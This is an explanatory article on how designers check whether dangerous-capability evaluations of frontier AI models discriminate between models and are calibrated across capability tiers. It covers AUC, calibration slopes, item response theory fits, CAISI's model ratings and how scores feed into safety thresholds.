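# Checking dangerous-capability evaluations for calibration and discrimination across capability tiers

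## What do discrimination and calibration mean for a dangerous-capability evaluation?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer networks or carrying out AI research without human direction. Companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, run these tests during development and before release, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

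The scores are a sound basis for that decision only if they have two properties, which statisticians call discrimination and calibration. Discrimination means that stronger models score higher than weaker ones. Calibration means that a given score corresponds to the level of ability readers infer from it. A test can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated, and a developer who checks only discrimination will not notice.

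### From scores to safeguards

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes the usual ways of turning test results into a judgement about risk. In a relative capability assessment, testers compare a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), the developer may not need to do more testing. In a bottleneck assessment, testers look for a particular skill whose absence holds attackers back, such as wet-lab competence, and often compare the model's results with those of human experts. Some developers go further and run a threat simulation, in which novices work through a stand-in for a large part of an attack, with and without the model.

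Comparing a new model with an old one mostly requires discrimination, because the tester only needs to know which is stronger. Comparing a model with an expert standard also requires calibration, because the tester needs to know what level of ability a score of, say, 70% represents.

Safety frameworks attach consequences to levels of ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each domain, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even during development, and the framework calls for halting further development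 until OpenAI has specified adequate ones.

OpenAI placed a model at its Critical threshold for the first time in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, after running additional evaluations on a system that it had earlier said might reach that level. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November that a second model with that rating had gone only to a small group of vetted customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass at each stage before it moves to the next.

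A wrong score for a weak model seldom changes any of this. The Frontier Model Forum points out that when a model is far from a threshold, even a significant measurement error would not make it appear close. Near the threshold that margin disappears, and a small gain on a benchmark may correspond to real progress towards a dangerous ability. Needless further testing takes time and money, but a missed capability may reach the public without the safeguards it needed, so the Forum expects developers to err towards testing too many models. An evaluation therefore most needs to be right about the strongest models, which are usually the ones on which it has the least track record.

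### The table behind every check

Nearly every check of discrimination or calibration starts from a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each item (a question or task in the benchmark). Each cell holds that model's result on that item. The average across a row is the model's score, and the average down a column indicates how hard the item is. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compiled such a table for twelve commercial models, using four-choice questions on hazardous chemistry and biology.

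If the tester runs each item once, the cell holds a success or a failure. But language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's expected accuracy on a question as the share of correct answers it would give over infinitely many attempts. One attempt gives a very noisy estimate of that share. Ten attempts give a better estimate, but if the true rate is 50%, its standard error is still about 16 percentage points.

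To check whether a score behaves the same way for weak and strong models, evaluation designers sort the models into capability tiers, which are groups with similar general capability. They define the tiers by something other than the benchmark under examination, such as results on unrelated benchmarks. If they used the benchmark's own scores, the top tier would outscore the bottom one by construction, so the gap would not be evidence that the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

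### Definitions from clinical prediction

The terms "discrimination" and "calibration" come from medicine, where researchers use them to judge formulas that predict a patient's risk of disease. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe discrimination as giving higher risk estimates to patients who have the event than to patients who do not, and calibration as agreement between the estimated and observed number of events. In an AI evaluation, the event is usually a model's success on an item.

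The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Applied to the rows of the table, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen model from the higher tier outscores a randomly chosen model from the lower one.

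The AUC depends only on the order of the numbers. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a formula that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 on data from 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, even though a woman almost certain to have cancer would then appear to have a risk under 1%.

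Calibration has no single measure of this kind, because predictions can go wrong in several ways. The crudest check, calibration in the large, tests whether the average predicted rate equals the average observed rate. ADNEX discriminated well but failed this check, because surgeons found 23% more malignant tumours than the formula implied.

The calibration slope measures whether predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough. It is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the predictions, and its ideal value is 1. Below 1, high predictions are too high and low predictions are too low, while above 1 the predictions are not extreme enough. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, which is close to ideal.

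A calibration plot gives more detail than either number. It plots predicted rates against observed rates, either in groups or as a smoothed curve. If calibration is perfect, every point falls on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number. To compute it, the analyst sorts predictions into bins, takes the absolute gap between the average prediction and the observed rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The result depends on how the analyst draws the bins. Van Calster and colleagues prefer the plot, with confidence intervals, because predictions can be too high in one range and too low in another, and a summary number does not show where.

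The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. When outcomes are uncertain, even correct probabilities give a score above zero. For example, predicting a 50% chance of heads for every toss of a fair coin gives a Brier score of 0.25.

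### An example with three tiers

Suppose a designer has a cyber-attack suite and a statistical model fitted to earlier results, usually an item response theory model, which places models' ability and items' difficulty on one scale. The statistical model predicts success rates of 20%, 50% and 80% for the low, middle and top tiers. The designer runs 100 attempts in each tier and observes 20%, 50% and 60%.

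The predictions put the tiers in the right order, which is enough for anyone who only wants to rank them. The predictions for the low and middle tiers are also exactly right, but the one for the top tier is 20 percentage points too high. The table below compares the measures for these predictions with those the designer would have got by predicting 60% for the top tier. It assumes that all attempts within a tier have the same chance of success.

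| Measure | Top tier predicted at 80% | Top tier predicted at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the predictions | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Average predicted minus average observed rate | 6.7 points | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 0.62 | 1 |
| ECE, with one bin per tier | 6.7 points | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.230 | 0.217 |

The AUC does not detect the error, because 60% and 80% both rank above 50%. The pooled average shows a gap of 6.7 points, which is a third of the real gap in the only tier where a release decision is likely to depend on the result. The Brier score barely changes because, as Yang and colleagues prove, a Brier score computed on single attempts equals the squared error against the true success rates plus the variance of the outcomes. Here the variance contributes 0.217 and the entire error in the top tier contributes 0.013.

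The slope of 0.62 is the clearest sign of a problem in the table, but it doesn't show which tier's prediction is wrong. If the designer corrected the predictions with the fitted regression line, they would become about 24%, 43% and 64%. This would improve the prediction for the top tier but worsen the predictions for the other two tiers, which had been accurate.

Real tables rarely include as many frontier models as older ones, so the ECE can hide a large error in the top tier. With nine models in the low tier, nine in the middle and two at the top, each attempting the same number of items, the ECE drops from 6.7 points to 2 while the top tier stays 20 points off. Errors can also cancel. If the low tier in the original table had succeeded 40% of the time, the average predicted and observed rates would both be 50%, and calibration in the large would look perfect. Reporting the gap for each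 tier separately solves both problems, but it requires enough data in each tier. For a precise calibration curve, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it, and few benchmarks offer anything similar for their top tier alone.

In the example, the designer overestimates the strongest models, which might lead to unnecessary safeguards. If the prediction were 60% and the models succeeded 80% of the time, the designer would be underestimating them, which is the dangerous error, yet every measure of order would look just as good.

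Discrimination without calibration is common in practice. In one clear example, Jin and colleagues used a language model to grade how well chatbots' safeguards held and how usable their harmful output was, and asked three experts to grade a sample as well. The model's scores fell in roughly the same order as the experts', with rank correlations of 0.78 for safeguards and 0.63 for harmful output, but they were 23.8 and 18.4 points higher, respectively, on a 100-point scale. The researchers concluded that they could use the model's scores to rank chatbots but not to measure absolute risk.

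Medicine has many more such cases, partly because researchers there check the order more often than the level. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which discrimination was reported for 63% of prediction models and calibration for only 36%. *The C-index illusion* (2026) describes seven reproduced survival models that all failed a calibration test. One had a C-index (the counterpart of the AUC for time until an event) of 0.96, which confirms that near-perfect ordering does not guarantee calibration. However, a failed test does not show how large the error is, and with enough data even a trivial error will fail, so the tiny p-values are not evidence of large errors.

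### What exactly is calibrated?

People who call an evaluation "well calibrated" may have any of several claims in mind, and evidence for one does little for the others.

The narrowest claim is about the predicted chance of success on an item. The three-tier example uses this kind of calibration, and designers can check it with the table alone by hiding some cells, predicting them from the rest and comparing the predictions with the actual results. Time horizons, which express ability as the length of task that a model completes at a stated rate, can also be used to make predictions of this kind. If the predictions are accurate, the statistical model describes the benchmark well, but this doesn't show whether the benchmark has anything to do with weapons or real networks.

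A broader claim is that the score measures ability outside the test. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests part of this claim. The researchers gave an AI judge only transcripts of tasks that models had solved correctly, and used its comparisons to predict the same models' ability on harder items that the judge never saw. The prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than if they had assigned every new model the average ability of older ones. The method failed, however, when a new kind of model appeared. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which came out in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before answering. The harder items also came from benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how well the method predicts ability outside them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that "capture the flag" exercises, the usual format for cyber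 tests, reproduce limited aspects of real attacks, and it suggests threat simulations as one way to learn what a bottleneck score corresponds to in more realistic settings.

Then there is the decision made at a threshold. A doctor who operates whenever the risk of cancer exceeds 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour removed, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless operation. Van Calster and colleagues insist that the threshold should come from those costs and not from whatever cut-off gives the neatest statistics. They recommend judging the result by its net benefit, which is

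net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

where *n* is the number of cases and *t* the threshold probability. By the same reasoning, a developer who thought that missing a dangerous model was 19 times as bad as restricting a harmless one should impose safeguards once the probability of danger reached 5%.

Calibration near the threshold directly affects such decisions. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. The second discriminates slightly better but overestimates risk. At the usual 20% threshold, the first selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the second selects 206.

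AI developers rarely have a probability to put into the formula. OpenAI defines its High and Critical thresholds by describing what a model can do, and its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends the safeguards. Someone must therefore judge which score matches the description, even if the evaluation is well calibrated on items. Even a well-calibrated measure of real ability would not make up for a threshold in the wrong place.

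Much research on the "calibration" of language models studies something different, which is whether a model's confidence in its own answers matches its accuracy. A model calibrated in this sense is right nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence. Yang and colleagues distinguish confidence in one particular answer from confidence in the model's overall chance of solving the question. The second is closer to what an evaluator needs, because it estimates the expected accuracy in a cell of the table. But the estimates still come from the model under study, through its own statements or through small classifiers trained on its internal activations. An evaluation can be perfectly calibrated even when the model is badly calibrated about itself. For example, if a model reports 99% confidence on every item but solves half of them, an evaluation that predicted a 50% success rate is perfectly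 calibrated.

### Two tails

Researchers who worry about "the tail" of an evaluation may mean the most capable models. These models form the top tier of the example, where there are few rows and the statistical model often has to extrapolate from weaker systems.

A score of zero may also mean that the model succeeds rarely. If a model completes a task in 1% of attempts, a tester who tries ten times will most likely see ten failures and record a zero. An attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63. Yang and colleagues found that a single attempt poorly predicts success over many attempts at mathematics questions. When they used the outcome of one answer to predict whether Qwen3-8B, a small open model, would solve a question at least once in *k* attempts, the mean squared error rose from 0.054 at one attempt to 0.154 at 64.

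Summary measures are even less useful for rare successes than for the top tier. If a designer predicts a success rate of 0.1% and the true rate is 1%, the error adds less than one percentage point to the ECE, even though the model succeeds ten times as often as predicted. Determining how many failures are needed to show that a capability is absent is a separate problem. The two tails also overlap, because the strongest models are usually the first to succeed on the hardest items, and those successes may at first be too rare to appear in a handful of attempts.

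## How do designers test whether a benchmark separates models?

A benchmark separates two models if the gap between their scores is larger than the gap a tester would expect between two runs of the same model. The simplest check is to run every model several times and compare the spread of scores across models with the spread across runs of the same model.

Suppose twenty models are run on a cyber suite. Their scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and each model's score has a standard deviation of 3 points from run to run. Variances add, so noise accounts for 9 of the 144 units of variance, or about 6%, and the suite separates the twenty models well. But the scores of the five strongest models might have a standard deviation of only 4 points. Noise would then account for 9 of 16 units, more than half of the variance among the models that matter most. The designer therefore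 needs to repeat the check within the top tier. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses regression models to divide the variance in benchmark results among its sources and to estimate how difficult each item is.

Few designers have repeated runs of every model, and some assume a noise level instead of measuring it. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rated 158 benchmarks using developers' published scores for 117 models. One of their measures is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the range between the highest and lowest score. That share is 91% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 62% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Another measure is the distance between the 10th and 90th percentile scores.

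The 2% threshold does not measure noise, however. If scores run from 70% to 85%, the threshold is 0.3 points, but one lucky success on a suite of 100 tasks adds a full point. HumanEval, a coding benchmark, separates 100% of pairs, but only four models have a score on it, so there are only six pairs. Zhu and colleagues varied the threshold between 0.5% and 5% and found that their overall ranking of benchmarks barely changed. This offers limited reassurance because about two thirds of the weight in the ranking comes from headroom and adoption, which don't depend on the threshold.

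Spread also doesn't show whether stronger models score higher. Both measures would give the same result for a benchmark on which every weak model beat every strong one. To check the order, the designer needs to know which models are stronger.

### Comparing tiers

After sorting models into capability tiers, the designer can compute the AUC between two tiers. If the top tier has three models and the tier below has five, there are 15 pairs with one model from each tier. If the top-tier model scores higher in 14 of them, the AUC is 14/15, or 0.93.

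With only a few models, even perfect separation of the tiers is weak evidence. If a benchmark ranked eight models at random, the three top-tier models would take the first three places once in 56 tries. With two models in the top tier and three below, the top two would come first once in ten tries.

The choice of tiers also affects the result. Almost any benchmark will separate the best models of 2026 from those of 2023, so an AUC of 1 between those groups is no reason to trust the benchmark near a threshold. Comparing neighbouring tiers is more useful, because a release decision usually concerns a model slightly stronger than one the developer has already judged safe. The AUC also ignores the size of each gap. Three models that each score only half a point above the weaker tier can produce a perfect AUC, so the designer still needs the noise check.

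The tiers must come from outside the benchmark, because tiers based on its own scores can look separated even when the models are equally able. For example, if 20 models each have a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, their scores will differ by luck, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the designer calls the ten highest scorers the top tier, that tier will lead by about 8 points on average, and the AUC will be 1 (leaving ties aside). If the designer ran the benchmark again, the same two groups would score the same on average.

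Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving one benchmark out at a time. To estimate the capability of the models on benchmark *b*, they count how often each model beats the others across all benchmarks except *b*, with ties counting as half a win. They use these estimates to judge a benchmark's headroom and adoption, but a designer could use the same procedure to set tiers.

Their version, though, lowers the win rate of models with few published results, so that a handful of wins doesn't count too much. A model with scores on 10 of the other 157 benchmarks has its win rate multiplied by about 0.83. As a side effect, tiers based on the adjusted win rate would partly sort models by how much their developers chose to publish.

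Leaving out a single benchmark may not be enough, either. If the remaining ones include another set of hacking challenges from the same source, the two may share quirks, so agreement between them proves little. But if the tiers are based on abilities too unrelated to hacking, even a good cyber benchmark can have a low AUC. For example, a model trained for security work might beat models from a higher general tier because it really is better at cyber attack. A low AUC is therefore a reason to investigate, but not enough by itself to reject the benchmark.

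### Finding items that do not separate

A few bad items may cause a poor result for the whole benchmark. The standard way to find them is to correlate success on each item with the total score on all the others. Designers leave the item out of the total because an item always correlates with a total that includes it. Tiers must come from outside the benchmark for the same reason.

The table below shows three items and six models, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. For simplicity, a model's score on the remaining items is the same in each case.

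| Score on the other items | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Item B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Item C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.62 |

All three items have the same success rate, so a designer who looked only at difficulty would miss the differences between them. Item A separates strong models from weak ones, item B adds noise, and item C counts against the stronger models.

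*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) lists four problems an item can have: the answer key is wrong, the grading is faulty, the question has more than one defensible answer, or the item tests a skill other than the intended one. A wrong key is the classic cause of a negative correlation, because better models give the right answer more reliably and lose the point for it. Ambiguity can produce a curve that rises and then falls, with middling models scoring higher than the best ones.

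A broken task, such as a hacking challenge whose target server does not start, usually gives no correlation because every model fails. In dangerous-capability tests, refusals can also make an item look reversed. If the strongest models have the strictest safeguards, they may decline a question they could answer, and a grader who counts refusals as failures may then score them below weaker models.

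Contamination, where a model's training data included the answer, is harder to spot this way. If weak models memorised the answer, the correlation falls. But if only the newest models were trained on it, and they are also the strongest, the item will appear to separate models extremely well, so a high correlation doesn't prove that an item is sound.

A low correlation also doesn't prove that an item is faulty, particularly with few models. If a random three of the six models in the table solved an item, two of the 20 equally likely patterns would give a correlation of −0.62 or lower. In a suite with hundreds of items, some sound ones may have low correlations by chance.

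Designers therefore use these statistics to decide which items a person should read first. Hardy and colleagues propose a statistic that measures, for each pair of items, how well success on one predicts success on the other, assuming only that the relationship never slopes downwards. An item that agrees with few others goes to the top of the reviewer's list. They tested the method on three AI benchmarks and two exams for people in which reviewers had already identified the bad items. It was consistently among the best of the methods compared at ranking bad items above good ones. It does not show what is wrong with an item, so a reviewer still has to read the item to find out.

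### The Rasch and 2PL models

Correlations with the total score require every model to attempt roughly the same items. Otherwise, a model that took an easy subset will appear strong. Item response theory (IRT) avoids this problem by estimating each model's ability and each item's difficulty together.

The simplest version is the Rasch model, also known as the one-parameter logistic or 1PL model. It gives the probability that model *i* solves item *j* as

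P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − bⱼ))

where θᵢ is the ability of the model and bⱼ is the difficulty of the item. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by *e*, or about 2.7, on every item. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance means odds of 3.)

The two-parameter or 2PL model adds a discrimination parameter, aⱼ:

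P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

Difficulty is the point on the ability scale where a model is as likely to succeed as fail, and discrimination is how sharply the chance of success changes around that point. If an item has a discrimination of 2, a model one unit below its difficulty succeeds 12% of the time and a model one unit above succeeds 88% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 38% and 62%, so the item separates the two models much less clearly. If discrimination is zero, every model has the same chance of success, and if it is negative, stronger models do worse, as on item C.

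The software finds the abilities and item parameters that make the observed table of successes and failures most likely. Ability and difficulty affect the predictions only through their difference, so the analyst sets the zero point of the scale by convention.

Many analysts do not let discrimination go below zero. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted 2PL models to the results of 102 language models and required every discrimination to be positive. They found that many of the items with low discrimination had the wrong answer marked as correct. However, this constraint puts a reversed item's discrimination near zero, so the item looks uninformative rather than reversed. Designers can find reversed items by also computing the plain correlation, which keeps its sign.

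*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) uses a richer, four-parameter model, which adds a floor for lucky guesses and a ceiling for items that even a very capable model sometimes fails. Both are plausible in dangerous-capability tests. A four-choice question on virology has a floor of about 25%, and a task with a faulty grading script may have a ceiling well below 100%. The method also estimates the uncertainty in each model's ability and the probability that one model is really better than another. This shows more directly than two point estimates whether the benchmark separates the models.

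The Rasch model leaves all of this out. Its advantage is that, if every AI model has taken every item, the number of correct answers an AI model gives contains all the information in the data about its ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* gives this as one reason for the Rasch model's special status in measurement. The Rasch ranking therefore agrees with the ranking by raw score. The two rankings may differ under the 2PL model because items with high discrimination count for more.

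### CAISI's scale

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, used the 1PL model in its May 2026 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and CAISI wanted to know how far it was behind the leading American models.

CAISI assembled a table of results for 35 models on the tasks of 16 benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then estimated one ability for each model and one difficulty for each task. It weighted the domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally, so domains with more tasks did not count for more. CAISI also held the computing budget and the agent software constant. Holding the software constant matters because, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, an agent benchmark tests a model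 together with the software that lets it use tools, and the estimated ability partly reflects that software.

To make the abilities easier to read, CAISI put them on a scale similar to the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 200 points mean three times the odds of solving a given task. One unit of θ is therefore about 182 points. The ratings, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Model | Rating |
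|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

The scale clearly separates the first three models. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.6 by 261 points, or about four times the odds. But the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini is only 51 points. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the uncertainty in that gap is about ±54 points, so the data do not quite establish which is better.

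Such a scale can mispredict a model's score on a particular benchmark. GPT-5.5 is 511 points above GPT-5.4 mini, so the scale implies that its odds of solving a given task are 3^(511/200) ≈ 16.6 times as high. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a CAISI benchmark of 285 difficult hacking challenges, GPT-5.4 mini scored 32%, or odds of 0.47. Multiplying by 16.6 gives odds of 7.8, which is a predicted score of about 89% for GPT-5.5, but it scored 71%.

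Sampling error in the ratings is too small to explain this, since even the ends of the combined confidence interval give predictions of 85% and 91%. So the scale seems to seriously overestimate the strongest model in the one domain that concerns dangerous capabilities.

However, this calculation overstates how much the average rises, because the factor of 16.6 applies to the odds on each task, not to an average across tasks of unequal difficulty. On tasks that GPT-5.4 mini nearly always solves, there is little room for improvement. On tasks that it almost never solves, GPT-5.5 may still fail most of the time even with 16.6 times the odds.

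A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the challenges fall into three equal groups, and GPT-5.5 has exactly 16.6 times the odds of GPT-5.4 mini on every one of them:

| Group of tasks | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest third | 72% | 98% |
| Middle third | 21% | 81% |
| Hardest third | 3% | 34% |
| Average | 32% | 71% |

These averages match the observed scores, even though the scale in the example is perfectly calibrated on every task. The 18-point discrepancy alone is therefore not evidence for or against good calibration. The real difficulties may be very different from those in the example. The rating also comes from all five domains, so GPT-5.5 could be less far ahead in cyber than overall.

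Other benchmarks in the evaluation show the same pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the same calculation predicts 98% for GPT-5.5, which scored 81%. On FrontierScience, it also predicts 98%, but the score was 79%. Unequal task difficulty could explain these gaps too, as could tasks that no model can pass because the grading is wrong. The 1PL model can't account for such tasks because it has no ceiling below 100%.

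A proper check would use the estimated difficulty of each of the 285 challenges to calculate GPT-5.5's chance of success on each one, then compare the average of those chances with 71%. Ideally, the fit would leave out GPT-5.5's own cyber results, which would otherwise influence the prediction. Agreement between predicted and observed scores across all the tasks together would not be enough, because the standard way of fitting a 1PL model forces each AI model's average prediction to match its average result when both averages use the same weights.

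CAISI's report gives benchmark averages and ratings but no task difficulties, though the centre said it planned to publish a fuller account of the method. In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that developers and evaluators should routinely publish results for each item, because nobody can assess claims about what a benchmark measures without them. The cyber example supports their proposal, since anyone with item-level results could settle the question in a few minutes.

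CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the cyber tasks and used its IRT model to estimate the rest, which gave a score of 32%. Comparing this score with DeepSeek's rating would be partly circular, because both depend on the same IRT model. Similarly, a designer who wanted to use CAISI's ratings to set tiers for checking CTF-Archive-Diamond would first have to refit the ratings without that benchmark.

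### How far can designers trust the fits?

CAISI says it chose the 1PL model because it is simple and predicts well, but the model assumes that all items discriminate equally. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT models to eight benchmarks with up to 192 language models. Statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, and within each one the most discriminating items had about ten times the discrimination of the least discriminating.

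But estimating each item's discrimination requires many test-takers. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a recommendation of at least 200 for a stable 2PL fit. With the paper's 15, the fit did not converge, and the estimated abilities ranged from −15.9 to 11.1, when a typical range is a few units either side of zero. The 1PL model converged on the same data and ranked the models exactly as their raw scores did. CAISI had only 35 test-takers, so its choice of the simpler model is easy to defend, even though the assumption behind it is probably false.

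Item difficulty is easier to estimate. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), researchers estimated item difficulties from 12 models, then refitted them 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. The difficulties stayed close to the original estimates, so no single model strongly affected the estimates. This is a mild test, though, because each refit still used 11 of the 12 models. Different items might be difficult for a new generation of models.

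Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested discrimination more strictly by checking whether it carried over to other models. They split their language models at random into two halves and fitted a 2PL model to each half. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked their discrimination in the second. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the items kept an average of only 28% of their first-half discrimination. On HarmBench, a similar set, they kept 38%.

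The drop has two causes. The 25 highest values in a list of noisy estimates will include many that are high by luck, and these tend to fall when they are estimated again on new data. The 2PL model makes this worse. If every model above some level happens to succeed on an item and every model below it fails, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step and the estimated discrimination grows without limit. This happens by chance more often when there are fewer models.

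The remedy was to add priors, which are assumptions about plausible values that pull extreme estimates towards the rest. The improvement was large, but the top 25 items still kept only 68% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

All eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones or tell the truth. None tests a dangerous capability, so the percentages may not carry over to a cyber suite, for example. But the problem comes from using few models and selecting the highest estimates, and both are at least as common in capability testing. Each half of the data had up to 96 models, nearly three times as many as CAISI's table.

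The estimates regularised with priors were good enough to be useful. The researchers chose 25-item tests using three quarters of the models and tried them on the remaining quarter. For refusal strictness, the short test had an error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for 25 random items. For sensitivity to harm in context, the advantage was negligible, at 0.065 against 0.067. They also had a program choose each item based on the model's previous answers. Ten items chosen this way did better than ten random ones on several benchmarks, but with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight.

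With real data, nobody knows the true abilities, so an analyst can check only whether estimates agree with one another. Simulation solves this because the analyst sets the true values. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, took realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial tables of results from them, and tried to recover the values they started with. They did this under 18,000 conditions, with three IRT models and four estimation methods: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network.

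The classical methods were sometimes too slow or demanding to run on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item statistics when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. Both conditions are normal in AI evaluation. Human exams have thousands of test-takers and perhaps a hundred questions, whereas AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions and a few dozen models, many of them closely related and similar in ability.

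Some IRT rankings may still be right, but a designer should simulate data of the same size and shape as the real table before relying on the fit, and should be especially careful about removing items based on their estimated discrimination.

### What the ability score assumes

A more basic objection applies even to a perfectly stable fit. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is always an inference about capability, and that the inference depends on a theory of what capability is. IRT's theory is that ability is a hidden quantity that produces successes and failures according to a particular formula. If the formula is wrong, the fit will still produce an ability estimate and a confidence interval for every model.

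The choice of theory can change the conclusion. Suppose a benchmark has four items of equal difficulty, two with a discrimination of 2 and two with a discrimination of 0.5. One model solves only the first two, and another solves only the last two. Both score 50%, but under the 2PL model their estimated abilities are 0.86 and −0.86. On a new item with the same difficulty and a discrimination of 2, their predicted chances of success would be 85% and 15%, respectively.

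Designers who report a plain average score also make an assumption about the items. Jo and Wilson argue that averaging treats every item as equally informative, and that evaluators rarely mention this.

IRT also assumes that, once ability is taken into account, errors on different items are independent. Jo and Wilson think that AI systems routinely violate this assumption. Changing the phrasing of the questions, the system prompt or the sampling settings can move results on many items in the same direction. The error bars from a standard IRT fit do not include these shifts, so they may be too narrow.

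The most important assumption for dangerous capabilities is probably that a single number can describe a model's ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variance in models' abilities across their eight safety benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless ones. If an analyst put both kinds of item on one scale, many good items would get a discrimination near or below zero because the two kinds measure different abilities, even if every answer key were correct.

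Capability benchmarks usually correlate more positively with one another. Hardy and colleagues suggest this is because language models share the same basic training objective, and they think a single ability may often be an adequate description. The evidence is mixed. Hofmann and colleagues used six benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and got better results with a separate scale for each than with one scale for all six.

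What a combined scale measures also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes an index that applies IRT to whole benchmarks instead of individual tasks, and other organisations use different mixes of benchmarks. CAISI's ratings show the gap between American and Chinese models widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* (2026) points out that the gap has stayed roughly constant on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. Both results can be accurate because they summarise different sets of tasks.

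For a decision about cyber safeguards, a designer can rely less on these choices by fitting the cyber tasks separately and comparing the resulting ability estimates with the plain averages. If both put the new model in the same position relative to older ones, it matters little which theory is right. If they disagree, the decision depends on the discrimination estimates, which are the least stable numbers in the fit.

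## How do they tell when it has stopped separating the strongest models?

A benchmark that separated last year's strongest models may not separate this year's. Once every new model solves nearly every item, the scores cluster just below 100%, and the small remaining differences are mostly luck. Designers call such a benchmark saturated. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

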